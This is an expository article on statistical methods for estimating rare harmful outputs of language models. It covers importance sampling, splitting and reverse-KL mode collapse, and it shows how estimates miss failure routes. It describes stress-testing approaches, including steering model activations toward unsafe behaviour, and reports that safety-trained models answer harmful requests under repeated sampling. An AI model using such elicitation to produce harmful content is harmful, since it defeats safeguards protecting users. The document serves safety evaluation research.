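# How importance sampling of rare model behaviour settles on one failure route and misses the others

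## Estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs

Rare-event estimation for language models means estimating how often a model produces outputs so uncommon that ordinary testing seldom finds them. The outputs of interest are usually harmful, such as instructions for a crime from a model trained to refuse. They matter because models are used so heavily that even rare outputs can occur often. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

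Counting failures among ordinary samples is too slow when failures are very rare, so researchers borrow methods from physics and engineering. The main one, importance sampling, draws outputs from an altered distribution that produces the harmful behaviour more often, then corrects for the alteration. The correction applies only to outputs that were sampled. If a model can produce the harmful output in several distinct ways and the altered distribution reaches only one of them, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error may not be detectable from the samples.

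### The model and the judge

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a complete output x, made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, is therefore a product:

m(x) = m(x₁) × m(x₂ | x₁) × m(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

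Here m stands for the target model, whose behaviour someone wants to measure, running under its ordinary settings with a fixed prompt. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from this product because it makes the model a random process of the kind physicists already know how to study. A prompt has a distribution over an enormous number of possible answers. Even GPT-2 Small, which is old and tiny by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that this allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token outputs.

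Something has to decide which of these outputs count as harmful. That is the job of a judge: a rule, or more often another language model, that reads an output x and returns h(x) = 1 if the output shows the behaviour and h(x) = 0 if it doesn't. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the judge that comes with StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. It grades answers from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful. The outputs with h(x) = 1 make up the rare event, and its probability is the sum

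p = Σ m(x) h(x)

over all possible outputs. This p is what everyone is trying to estimate.

The estimated probability p depends on the judge as much as on the model. Angell and colleagues list the fallibility of judges among their limitations, and the problem is serious when p is small. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 produces as many hits as a real failure rate of one in 10,000. None of the sampling methods below can correct this error, because they take the judge as given and estimate how often it returns 1.

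### Naive sampling

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw n outputs from the target model and report the fraction that the judge marks. This is naive sampling (statisticians call it direct or plain Monte Carlo). It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals p. It is also very expensive when p is small. The chance of seeing no hit at all in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the typical error relative to p is about 1/√(np). For p = 0.0001 this gives:

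| Samples | Expected hits | Chance of no hit | Typical relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 316% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically 0 | 10% |

If a model produces a harmful output with probability p = 10⁻⁴, an evaluator who draws 1,000 samples will find none about nine times in ten. Finding none gives a 95% confidence upper bound on p of about 0.003. This bound is thirty times the true value, and zero hits would give the same bound if p were 10⁻²⁰.

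In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to compare two secret tokens using a function whose running time leaks nothing about the secret. The model fails when it writes a plain equality test instead. Two thousand samples typically contain no failures, whether taken before or after the training, so they are too few to show whether the training helped. It took a few hundred thousand samples to establish that it had.

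Small tests can also make a model look safer than it is, which is the more worrying error. Angell and colleagues gave 313 StrongREJECT requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to get around the training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests had at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the additional harmful answers may be mistakes by the judge, since it had so many chances to make one. But it would take a lot of judge error to explain the whole gap, and the simplest reading is that the models refuse many of these requests with high probability but not every time.

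### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution q, the proposal, which produces the rare event more often than the target model does. The derivation takes one line. Multiply and divide each term of the sum for p by q(x):

p = Σ m(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [m(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over samples from q. The quantity in brackets is the importance weight, w(x) = m(x)/q(x), which is the output's probability under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimate of p is the mean of w(x) × h(x) over n outputs drawn from q. Outputs outside the rare event contribute zero, and those inside it contribute their weight, which is small when the proposal makes them much more probable than the target model does.

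Suppose the target model produces a harmful output with probability 10⁻⁴, and a proposal distribution raises the probability of every harmful output by the same factor, so that half its samples are harmful. That factor is 5,000, so each harmful sample has weight 1/5,000 = 0.0002. A run of 1,000 samples gives about 500 harmful ones, and the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 10⁻⁴, with a typical error of about 3%. Naive sampling would need ten million samples to be as accurate. Real proposals fall well short of this. Angell and colleagues build their proposals by pushing the target model's internal activations towards unsafe behaviour. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling, which is enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

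The estimate is unbiased as long as q(x) is above zero for every output in the rare event that the target model can produce. This condition is weak, because a proposal can satisfy it while giving some harmful output a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which is so low that the output will in practice never appear in a sample.

How good the estimate is depends on more than the hit rate. Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts. Let r be the share of the proposal's samples that land in the rare event. Then the squared relative error is

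(1/n) × [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ]

where D measures how far the proposal has distorted the proportions among harmful outputs. (It is a chi-square divergence, for readers who know the term.) D is zero if the proposal inflates all harmful outputs by the same factor, as in the example just given. It becomes large if the proposal makes some of them very common and leaves others that the target model does produce nearly as rare as before, or rarer. A high hit rate does nothing to prevent that.

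### The ideal proposal

The formula also shows what a perfect proposal would be. It would always land in the rare event, so r = 1, and it would keep the target model's proportions there, so D = 0. Both terms vanish. The distribution that does this is the target model restricted to the rare event and rescaled to sum to one:

q*(x) = m(x) h(x) / p

Every sample from q* is a hit with weight m(x)/q*(x) = p, so a single sample would give p exactly.

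The problem is that the formula contains the unknown p. One can sample from q* without knowing p by running the target model and discarding everything the judge doesn't mark, but this is naive sampling again and takes about 10,000 draws per sample kept.

The alternative is to generate from q* token by token. This requires knowing the probability V that an output beginning with a given prefix will end in the rare event, which Liu and colleagues call the prefix value function. The ideal proposal multiplies the target model's probability for each possible next token by the ratio of V after that token to V before it. If a word would raise the chance of a harmful ending from 0.001 to 0.01, the ideal proposal makes that word ten times as probable. But computing V exactly means summing over every possible continuation, which is infeasible beyond a few tokens with 50,257 choices per step. Before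 any token is generated, V equals p, so, as Yang and colleagues observe, computing V would solve the original problem. Training a second model to predict V is difficult for the same reason, since it needs examples of harmful outputs and ordinary sampling produces, on average, one per 1/p attempts.

Practical methods therefore approximate q* by choosing a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and searching it for a member that resembles q*. Problems arise from the parts of q* that the approximation leaves out.

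### Splitting

Splitting estimates the same probability, p, without a separate proposal. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) traces both families of methods to the 1950s. Splitting needs a score that ranks samples by how close they look to the rare event, and a series of increasing thresholds, the last of which is the event itself. A sample that clears the last threshold has cleared all the lower ones, so p equals the chance of clearing the first threshold, times the chance of clearing the second given the first, and so on. If four steps each let through a tenth of the samples, p is 0.1⁴ = 10⁻⁴, and a chance of one in ten is easy to measure. Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe the usual adaptive procedure in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. It starts with a population of samples, sets the next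 threshold from their scores, discards the samples below it, copies the survivors to refill the population, and perturbs the copies at random so that they are no longer identical. It repeats these steps until the population reaches the event, then multiplies the surviving fractions together. Liu and colleagues apply a related method to half-written outputs. At fixed checkpoints, their algorithm sorts prefixes into groups, copies prefixes in the small groups, removes some from the large ones, and divides each group's probability among its members so that the total stays the same. Every token still comes from the target model.

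### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Researchers ask two different questions about language models under the heading of rare events, and the answers are not interchangeable.

One question is how often a prompt drawn at random from a specified distribution triggers a given response when the model responds deterministically. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this in transformers of one to four layers. They searched for strings of random tokens that make one chosen token the model's top prediction, an event with probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The setting is artificial, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges in a companion post, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, that a filter could easily block any single token people worried about. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral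 Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, ask the same question about whole responses, such as very long or endlessly repetitive ones. They warn that their probabilities hold for an artificial distribution of prompts and do not estimate how common the behaviour is in use.

The other question is how often the model's own randomness leads to a harmful output when the prompt is fixed. Angell, Dorman, Liu, Reichherzer and Yang and their colleagues work in this setting, and this section has defined p for it. The same algebra applies to inputs if x stands for a prompt and m for the distribution of prompts.

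A probability estimated for a fixed prompt applies only to that prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the StrongREJECT requests without trying to make them more effective, and the estimates changed by orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5.0 × 10⁻¹² in the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ in the most harmful of 25 rewordings. Ordinary sampling can easily check the higher figure, but the lower one is too small to check that way, and an importance sampling estimate that small might be badly wrong.

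### Routes to the same event

The judge returns 1 for every harmful output and does not record how the model reached it, though there is often more than one way. Suppose the event is a false answer to a question about when a small town's library opened. The model might invent a local history book and take a date from it, or it might misread the question as being about the town museum and correctly give the museum's opening date. Both answers are false, but they have little text in common. Many small variations on either one are correct or admit to not knowing.

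Here, a route is a group of similar outputs, or similar generation paths, that end in the rare event and are separated from other such groups by outputs that do not. The secure-comparison test by Reichherzer and colleagues has essentially one route, because the model completes a single expression and fails by writing a plain equality test. When they had the model complete whole function bodies, the failures took several forms.

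Sometimes a model reaches a rare behaviour by a route that nobody anticipated. Dorman and colleagues studied a small model trained on children's stories and asked how often it writes text that is very hard to read. Their readability index rises with the number of characters per word and the number of words per sentence, so a text can score high through long words or long sentences. In many of the extreme outputs they found, the model had got stuck repeating a syllable, producing one enormous "word" rather than sophisticated writing.

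How finely to divide routes is partly a matter of judgement. An invented book and an invented expert could count as one route or two. The division matters for sampling when a proposal might make one group of outputs much more likely while barely raising the probability of another.

As a running example, suppose the probability of a false answer to the library question is p = 10⁻⁴. Route A, the invented source, accounts for 6 × 10⁻⁵ of this, and route B, the misread question, accounts for 4 × 10⁻⁵. A million naive samples would contain about 60 false answers by route A and 40 by route B. A thousand naive samples would usually contain no false answers, and only about one such set in 440 would contain both routes. A thousand samples from the ideal proposal would include roughly 600 by route A and 400 by route B, and each sample would have a weight of exactly 10⁻⁴. A researcher setting out to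 measure p doesn't know any of these figures, or that there are two routes.

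## What a missed route does to the estimate

Suppose a researcher's proposal for the library question learns to sample answers with an invented source (route A, probability 6 × 10⁻⁵) but not answers that come from misreading the question (route B, probability 4 × 10⁻⁵). The effect on the estimate depends on whether the proposal makes route B impossible or just very unlikely.

### When the proposal never produces route B

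The expected value of the importance sampling estimate is a sum over the outputs that q can produce:

Σ q(x) × [m(x) / q(x)] × h(x) = Σ m(x) h(x), over outputs with q(x) > 0

The q(x) cancels, as it did when q covered the whole event, but the sum now leaves out every output on route B, so it equals the probability of route A alone, 6 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate converges to that figure, which is 40% too low. Drawing more samples shrinks the error bar but does not remove this bias.

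The better the proposal is on route A, the more reliable the wrong estimate looks. If q is the target model restricted to route A and rescaled, every sample is a false answer and every weight is exactly 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the standard error is zero. The ideal proposal for the whole event would give the same results except that every weight would be 10⁻⁴, so a researcher who doesn't know p can't tell which constant is correct.

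A proposal probability of exactly zero is fairly easy to avoid, because a language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary some probability. A zero can still occur if the software discards unlikely tokens before sampling, as many text generators do. Angell and colleagues rule this out by mixing some of the target model's token probabilities into the proposal.

### When route B is possible but very unlikely

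Now let the proposal take route B with probability 10⁻⁶ and route A the rest of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all outputs on a route have the same weight. Then:

- weight on route A ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵ / 1 = 0.00006
- weight on route B = 4 × 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁶ = 40

The estimate's expected value is 0.00006 + 10⁻⁶ × 40 = 10⁻⁴, so the estimate is unbiased. But 40% of that value comes from a sample that appears once in a million draws.

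With 1,000 samples per run, route B appears in about one run in 1,000. The other runs all give the same estimate, 0.00006. The run that includes route B gives about 0.04, which is 400 times the true probability. The average over all the runs is correct, although no single run gives the correct probability.

In practice the weights would vary within a route. If the weights on route A had a standard deviation of half their mean, a typical run would give an estimate of 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.2 × 10⁻⁵. The true value would be about 40 standard errors from the estimate.

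Larger samples help slowly:

| Samples | Chance that route B never appears | Estimate if it never appears | Estimate if it appears once | True relative error | Naive sampling's relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.00006 | 0.04 | 1,265% | 316% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.00006 | 0.004 | 400% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.00006 | 0.0005 | 126% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 0.00006 | 0.0001 | 40% | 10% |

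The last two columns come from the variance. For a single sample this is the mean of the squared weight minus the square of the mean:

(0.00006)² + 10⁻⁶ × 40² − (10⁻⁴)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻³

Naive sampling has a per-sample variance of p(1 − p), or about 10⁻⁴. The collapsed proposal's variance is therefore sixteen times higher, even though all its samples are false answers, compared with only one in 10,000 for naive sampling. In the variance formula from Yang and colleagues, the collapsed proposal has a hit rate r of 1 and a distortion D of about 160,000.

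A proposal can do worse than naive sampling even when its probability of taking route B is higher than 10⁻⁶. If that probability is ε, route B adds (4 × 10⁻⁵)²/ε to the variance, which exceeds the whole variance of naive sampling once ε drops below 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The target model takes route B with probability 4 × 10⁻⁵, so a proposal that makes the route just 2.5 times rarer does no better than naive sampling, however well it samples route A.

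Language models can easily produce factors of this size, because an output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a false answer on route B is 50 tokens long and the proposal makes each token 2% less probable than the target model does, the whole answer becomes about 2.7 times less probable. At 7% per token, it becomes nearly 40 times less probable, roughly the ratio in the worked example.

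Variance may be too harsh a standard when the missed route is a modest part of the total. With 1,000 samples, naive sampling usually gives zero, and otherwise 0.001 or more, which is at least ten times too high. An estimate of 0.00006 is closer to the truth than either, and missing 40% of p matters little to somebody who only needs the order of magnitude. But if route B carried 99% of p, the typical estimate would be 100 times too low, and the weights would look just as even. Naive sampling also has the advantage that its upper bound after zero hits lies above the true value.

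In the exceptional run, the researcher sees 999 weights of 0.00006 and one of 40, and the estimate is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.04. The method is unbiased only if the large weight is kept, though the researcher may be tempted to delete it as a software bug. A researcher who always deletes such weights gets 6 × 10⁻⁵ every time, just as if the proposal could not produce route B.

### Aiming at the likeliest failure

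Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models. Large deviations theory describes how probabilities shrink as an event becomes rarer, and one of its main lessons is that a very rare event, when it happens, almost always happens in the likeliest way. This suggests doing importance sampling by finding the likeliest failure and shifting the distribution so that this failure becomes typical. For example, to estimate the chance that a sum of many random steps passes a high level, one draws the steps from a distribution with a higher average, chosen so that the sum usually lands near that level. This shift is usually called exponential tilting.

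The recipe can reduce variance by many orders of magnitude, but it can also provably perform badly. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives examples. In some, the variance shrinks more slowly than that of a naive estimator. In others, it grows as the event becomes rarer, or is infinite. In all the examples, the rare event can happen in more than one way.

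For example, suppose Z is a standard normal variable and the rare event is Z ≥ 3 or Z ≤ −3.2. The event has probability 0.0020, and the lower tail contributes 34% of that. The most likely failure point is 3, so the recipe centres the proposal there. The weight of a sample z is then exp(4.5 − 3z), which is 0.011 at z = 3 and 1.3 million at z = −3.2.

For the upper tail alone, this is a good proposal, with a variance about 200 times smaller than naive sampling's. But about three in every ten billion draws land in the lower tail, with weights in the millions. They raise the per-sample variance to about 3,400, which is 1.7 million times naive sampling's 0.002. A typical run contains no lower-tail draws and gives an estimate of 0.00135, which is 34% too low.

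Moving the two thresholds out to 6 and −6.4 makes the event much rarer. The lower tail's share of the probability falls from 34% to 7%, while the variance rises to about 1.5 × 10¹⁵. Large deviations theory neglects the second tail because its share vanishes in the limit, and the estimate from a typical run does become nearly right. But a route can make the variance very large even when it contributes almost nothing to the probability.

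With language models, a typical run can also be wrong. The prompt, the model and the judge are fixed, so p is fixed too, and the less likely routes need not contribute a negligible share of it. In the library example, the neglected route contributes 40% of the probability, so a typical run underestimates p.

Glasserman and Wang fixed their examples by giving explicit weight to the less likely paths. Chan and Lai (2007) later responded to the same examples with mixtures of proposals in *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities*.

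### How many samples would be enough?

Because a few improbable runs can dominate the variance, it often exaggerates how many samples importance sampling needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, looked for a better guide and found one in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a rare event the relevant quantity is

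L = the average of log[q*(x) / q(x)] over outputs x drawn from the ideal proposal q*

They showed that roughly exp(L) samples are both necessary and sufficient to bring the ratio of the estimate to p close to 1, provided that log[q*(x)/q(x)] doesn't vary much between one harmful output and another. The full statement includes that variation. With exp(L + t) samples, the average relative error is at most

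e^(−t/4) + 2 × √P

where P is the probability that the log ratio of an output drawn from q* exceeds L + t/2. A companion bound covers samples of size exp(L − t), and shows that they are too few when the log ratios cluster around L.

In the library example the ratio q*/q is 0.6 on route A and 0.4/10⁻⁶ = 400,000 on route B. The logarithms are −0.5 and 12.9, so

L = 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 12.9 ≈ 4.85

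and exp(L) is about 130. Taken at face value, the rule asks for 130 samples. A run of that size would contain route B about once in 7,700 attempts.

The theorem is correct, but its condition isn't met here because the log ratios form two clumps about 13 units apart, with their average in the empty space between them. The full bound allows for this, but it gives no useful guarantee until the sample size reaches about 1.2 billion, so the researcher has no answer for sample sizes between 130 and 1.2 billion.

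The average understates how many samples are needed because taking logarithms before averaging reduces the influence of the huge ratio on route B. If the proposal made route B another thousand times rarer, finding it would take a thousand times as many samples, but L would rise by only 2.8 and exp(L) would be only 16 times larger. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives minimum sample sizes of this kind from both the KL and the chi-square divergence, and constructs quantities that importance sampling is likely to get badly wrong with fewer samples.

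In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) consider a sequence of increasingly difficult problems, with a sample size n for each. They prove that the ratio of the estimate to p converges to 1 if and only if q*(x)/q(x), divided by n, goes to zero in probability for outputs drawn from q*. This condition depends on the distribution of q*(x)/q(x), whereas exp(L) depends only on the average of its logarithm. In the library example, q*(x)/q(x) is 400,000 for 40% of the outputs drawn from q*, so n has to be many times larger than 400,000. This agrees with the table above, where a million samples still miss route B 37% of the time.

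Beh and colleagues also prove that the estimate can fail to converge even when the expected number of hits grows without limit. Their most encouraging result concerns normal distributions and an event that lies on one side of a plane. As p goes to zero, the sample size can grow arbitrarily slowly with the best-fitting normal proposal, whereas naive sampling needs many more than 1/p samples. But such an event has only one route, and it is an open question whether events of a general shape allow a similar improvement.

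Researchers can't use these formulas to decide when to stop, because computing L or the distribution of q*/q requires knowing the ideal proposal. Instead, they usually estimate the variance from the samples and stop when it looks small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this rule is flawed in principle. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance. Yet some problems need arbitrarily many more samples than others. The sample size in the proof can be extremely large (the upper limit is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), so the theorem is of little direct use.

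Chatterjee and Diaconis give a small example that is closer to what happens with a missed route. The proposal picks each of a million numbered points with equal probability. The target distribution puts slightly more than half its probability on the last point and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The last point has a weight of about 500,000, and every other point has weight 1/2. In 999 runs out of 1,000, a thousand samples miss the last point. All the weights are then equal and the estimated variance is zero, but the estimate of the total probability is 0.5 when it should be 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis offer this as a counterexample to their own diagnostic, which is based on the largest weight's share of the total. They expect the diagnostic to work in many natural problems, but here it fails to detect that the samples missed the last point.

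### Evidence from language models

The results so far are theorems and arithmetic, but Liu and colleagues provide some measurements from a language model. They compared their weighted ensemble method with two methods that build proposals. One is twisted SMC, which learns functions that steer generation towards the rare event as the text grows. The other is the method of Angell and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues call LMTailRisk. The target model was TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and the rare event was a story that a classifier scored as toxic.

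For one story opening, the estimated probability of a toxic story was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, based on about a million naive samples. Each proposal method drew 14,336 samples per run, about 45% of them toxic. Over 40 runs, the estimates had a standard deviation of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ for Twisted SMC and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for LMTailRisk. Naive sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. By this measure, both methods did worse than naive sampling even though they found toxic stories nearly half the time, as happens with the collapsed proposal in the library example.

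A missed route could explain this, but so could very uneven weights within a single route. The comparison is also rough, because the reference probability is based on only 13 toxic stories and 40 runs is a small sample for measuring a spread that a few extreme estimates may dominate.

Another of their tests shows missing mass more directly. With a different opening, about a rhinoceros, they set up both methods for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5. They then kept the same samples and used them to estimate the probability of reaching lower thresholds:

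| Toxicity threshold | Naive reference | Twisted SMC | LMTailRisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.53 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4.5 | 6.58 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.53 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.79 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ |

At the loosest threshold, Twisted SMC's estimate was 61% too low and LMTailRisk's was 58% too low. The reference estimate at that threshold is based on about 300 toxic stories and has an error of around 6%, so noise in it can't explain gaps this large. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 added about 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ to the true probability, but the two methods captured only 27% and 31% of that increase, respectively. The weighted ensemble method, which draws every token from the target model, was off by between 1% and 14%, depending on how it grouped the unfinished stories.

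Liu and colleagues point out that the ideal proposal for the strict event gives zero probability to the milder stories that the looser definition adds, so reweighting its samples cannot recover those stories. The proposals in the test were not ideal and did produce some of them. If the proposals gave every milder story at least a tiny probability, the reused estimates were still unbiased in theory, and they came out too low because the runs were unlikely to draw the stories with large weights.

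The test does not show that either method missed a separate route. Stories scoring 3 or 4 may be milder versions of those scoring 5, with no gap between them. The researchers also changed the event after setting up the proposals. On the original event, both estimates were within 8% of the reference. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the reference itself, which is based on only about 46 toxic stories.

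## How training by KL divergence selects one route

Researchers usually get a proposal by training it. They choose a measure of how far the proposal q is from the ideal proposal q*, and adjust q in small steps to reduce it. The measure is often the KL divergence, which comes in two directions:

- reverse KL = the average of log[q(x) / q*(x)] over outputs x drawn from q
- forward KL = the average of log[q*(x) / q(x)] over outputs x drawn from q*

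Both are zero when q matches q* exactly and positive otherwise. Forward KL is the quantity L in Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample-size rule.

### The price of leaving out a route

In the library example, q* takes route A (the invented source) with probability 0.6 and route B (the misread question) with probability 0.4. Suppose q never takes route B and keeps q*'s relative probabilities within route A. Then q(x) = q*(x)/0.6 for every output that q produces, so reverse KL is log(1/0.6), or about 0.51. Forward KL is infinite, because it averages log(q*(x)/q(x)) over outputs from q*, and q(x) is zero for 40% of them.

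Reverse KL stays modest even when q misses most of the event. If q is perfect on routes that carry a share s of the event's probability and skips the rest, its reverse KL is log(1/s), which is only 4.6 when q misses 99% of the event. Small errors on a long answer can easily raise reverse KL more than a missing route does. If a proposal covers both routes in the right proportions but small errors in its token probabilities add 0.02 per token, its reverse KL is 1.0 for a 50-token answer. That is higher than the reverse KL of the proposal that never takes route B.

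*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) gives the standard summary that reverse KL is "mode-seeking", while forward KL is "mass-covering" but leads the model to put some probability on outputs that the target rarely produces. That drawback is minor for importance sampling, because samples outside the rare event only waste computation, whereas a missing route makes the estimate wrong. Forward KL is therefore the more suitable measure, but computing it takes samples from q*, which the researcher lacks. Reverse KL needs only samples from q, which are easy to generate.

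### Why an undrawn route adds nothing to the gradient

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters changes the divergence fastest. For reverse KL it is

the average over q of log[q(x) / q*(x)] × ∇log q(x)

where ∇log q(x) is the parameter change that makes output x more probable. Training steps against the gradient, so it makes x less probable if q produces it too often and more probable if q produces it too seldom. The software estimates the average from a batch of samples drawn from q, and an output that isn't in the batch contributes no term. Hackett, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Flow-based sampling for multimodal distributions in lattice field theory*, make the same point about any model that trains on its own samples: if it never draws from a mode (their word for a separate region of high probability), training doesn't penalise it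 for modelling that mode badly.

Suppose training can change only one thing, the share b of the proposal's samples that take route B, and does so by adjusting the log-odds log[b/(1 − b)]. The exact gradients are then easy to work out:

| Route B's share in q | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Size of reverse KL gradient | Size of forward KL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
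| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| 0.000001 | 0.51 | 4.85 | 0.00001 | 0.40 |

As route B disappears, the forward KL gradient grows towards 0.4, while the reverse KL gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to b. At b = 10⁻⁶, the reverse gradient is about 30,000 times smaller than the forward one. This figure is an average over batches. Nearly every batch of 1,000 samples contains no route B answer and gives almost no push towards route B.

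The correct share is still the only minimum of reverse KL in this example. Training with exact gradients would eventually reach it, but would take an extremely long time.

### Collapse in variational inference and lattice physics

Statisticians and physicists have studied this failure in models much simpler than language models. In *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) trained models by reverse KL to match a target made of two round clouds of points, one with twice the weight of the other. The clouds lay in opposite directions from the origin, each at distance R. In the simplest experiments the model was also a pair of clouds, so it could represent the target perfectly.

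Training often failed to cover both target clouds, in two ways. The first appeared when the researchers fixed the two model clouds at the correct weights and trained only their centres. Both centres could then move to the same target cloud, which the researchers call mean alignment. This happened only when R exceeded a critical value, and then only from some random starting points, so restarting the training could help if the number of dimensions wasn't too large.

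When they trained the weights as well, both centres first drifted towards the same target cloud. Once one had settled there, the other's weight began to shrink. Because the gradient on a centre is proportional to its weight, the second centre almost stopped moving. This vanishing-weight mechanism is essentially what happens to b in the table above. For moderate R, the lost weight recovered after a delay that grows roughly like exp(R²), so going from R = 2 to R = 3 makes the delay about 150 times longer. Beyond the critical separation, the weight did not recover.

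Soletskyi and colleagues then repeated the test with normalizing flows, neural networks that turn random noise into samples and compute the probability density of each one. They ran ten random seeds per setting, in up to 128 dimensions. The flows also collapsed beyond a critical separation, which in most set-ups shrank as the number of dimensions grew. The exception was a flow whose starting noise already formed two clusters, where some seeds avoided collapse at every separation tested. Training may therefore lose one route even when the model can represent both.

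Lattice field theory, in which physicists simulate a field on a grid of points, provides a more realistic case. Hackett and colleagues trained flows by reverse KL on a 10 × 10 grid where the field has two preferred states. They varied how well separated the two states were:

- When the states overlapped, the flow began on one and gradually learned both.
- At an intermediate separation, it sampled one state until about training step 22,000, then abruptly found the other. The loss fell when it did, as one would expect if covering both states is the true minimum.
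- When the states were well separated, it settled on one and stayed there for the whole run.

In another set of runs, the two states had unequal probability. Hackett and colleagues saw that early in training the flow collapsed onto the less probable state in roughly half of the runs or more. They suspect a bias in the network's architecture. Those models did later learn both states. The proportion is only a rough observation, because the researchers didn't study systematically how the results varied with the random seed. The result is still a reason not to assume that the route a proposal finds is the main one.

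A language-model proposal could also settle on the smaller route just because training found it first. If training starts from the target model and draws 1,000 answers per batch, the first false answer about the library appears after about ten batches. That answer has a 40% chance of taking route B. Training then makes answers that take the same route more common, whichever route that is, so they make up more of the later hits.

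Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023) found the same effect on an estimate in physics. In *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories*, they used flows to estimate a system's free energy on a 64 × 8 grid. The free energy depends on the logarithm of a normalising constant, which plays the same role as p does here. When the field had two well-separated states, flows trained by reverse KL gave biased estimates. They say the difficulty of crossing between states has moved from sampling to training.

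### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Many people who train language models minimise reverse KL without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, receives a reward R(x) for each, and changes so as to earn more. To stop it from drifting into nonsense, researchers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model m. The quantity to maximise is

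J(q) = the average of R(x) over q − β × KL(q‖m)

where KL(q‖m) is the average of log[q(x)/m(x)] over q, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Putting both terms inside one logarithm gives

J(q) = −β × the average over q of log[ q(x) / (m(x) × exp(R(x)/β)) ]

The expression m(x) × exp(R(x)/β) doesn't sum to one, so call its sum Z and define g(x) = m(x) × exp(R(x)/β) / Z. Then

J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q‖g)

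Because Z doesn't depend on q, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising reverse KL to g, the original model with its probabilities tilted towards high reward. This result is well known, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose the reward is the judge's verdict, 1 for a false answer and 0 otherwise. Then g multiplies the probability of every false answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling. With p = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.1, about 69% of samples from g would be false answers, still split 60 to 40 between the routes. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that g approaches the ideal proposal q* as β shrinks, so perfect training with a yes-or-no judge would give an excellent proposal.

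Training can't minimise reverse KL to q* directly, without the tilting, because the divergence is infinite. A standard language model gives some probability to outputs outside the event, where q* is zero.

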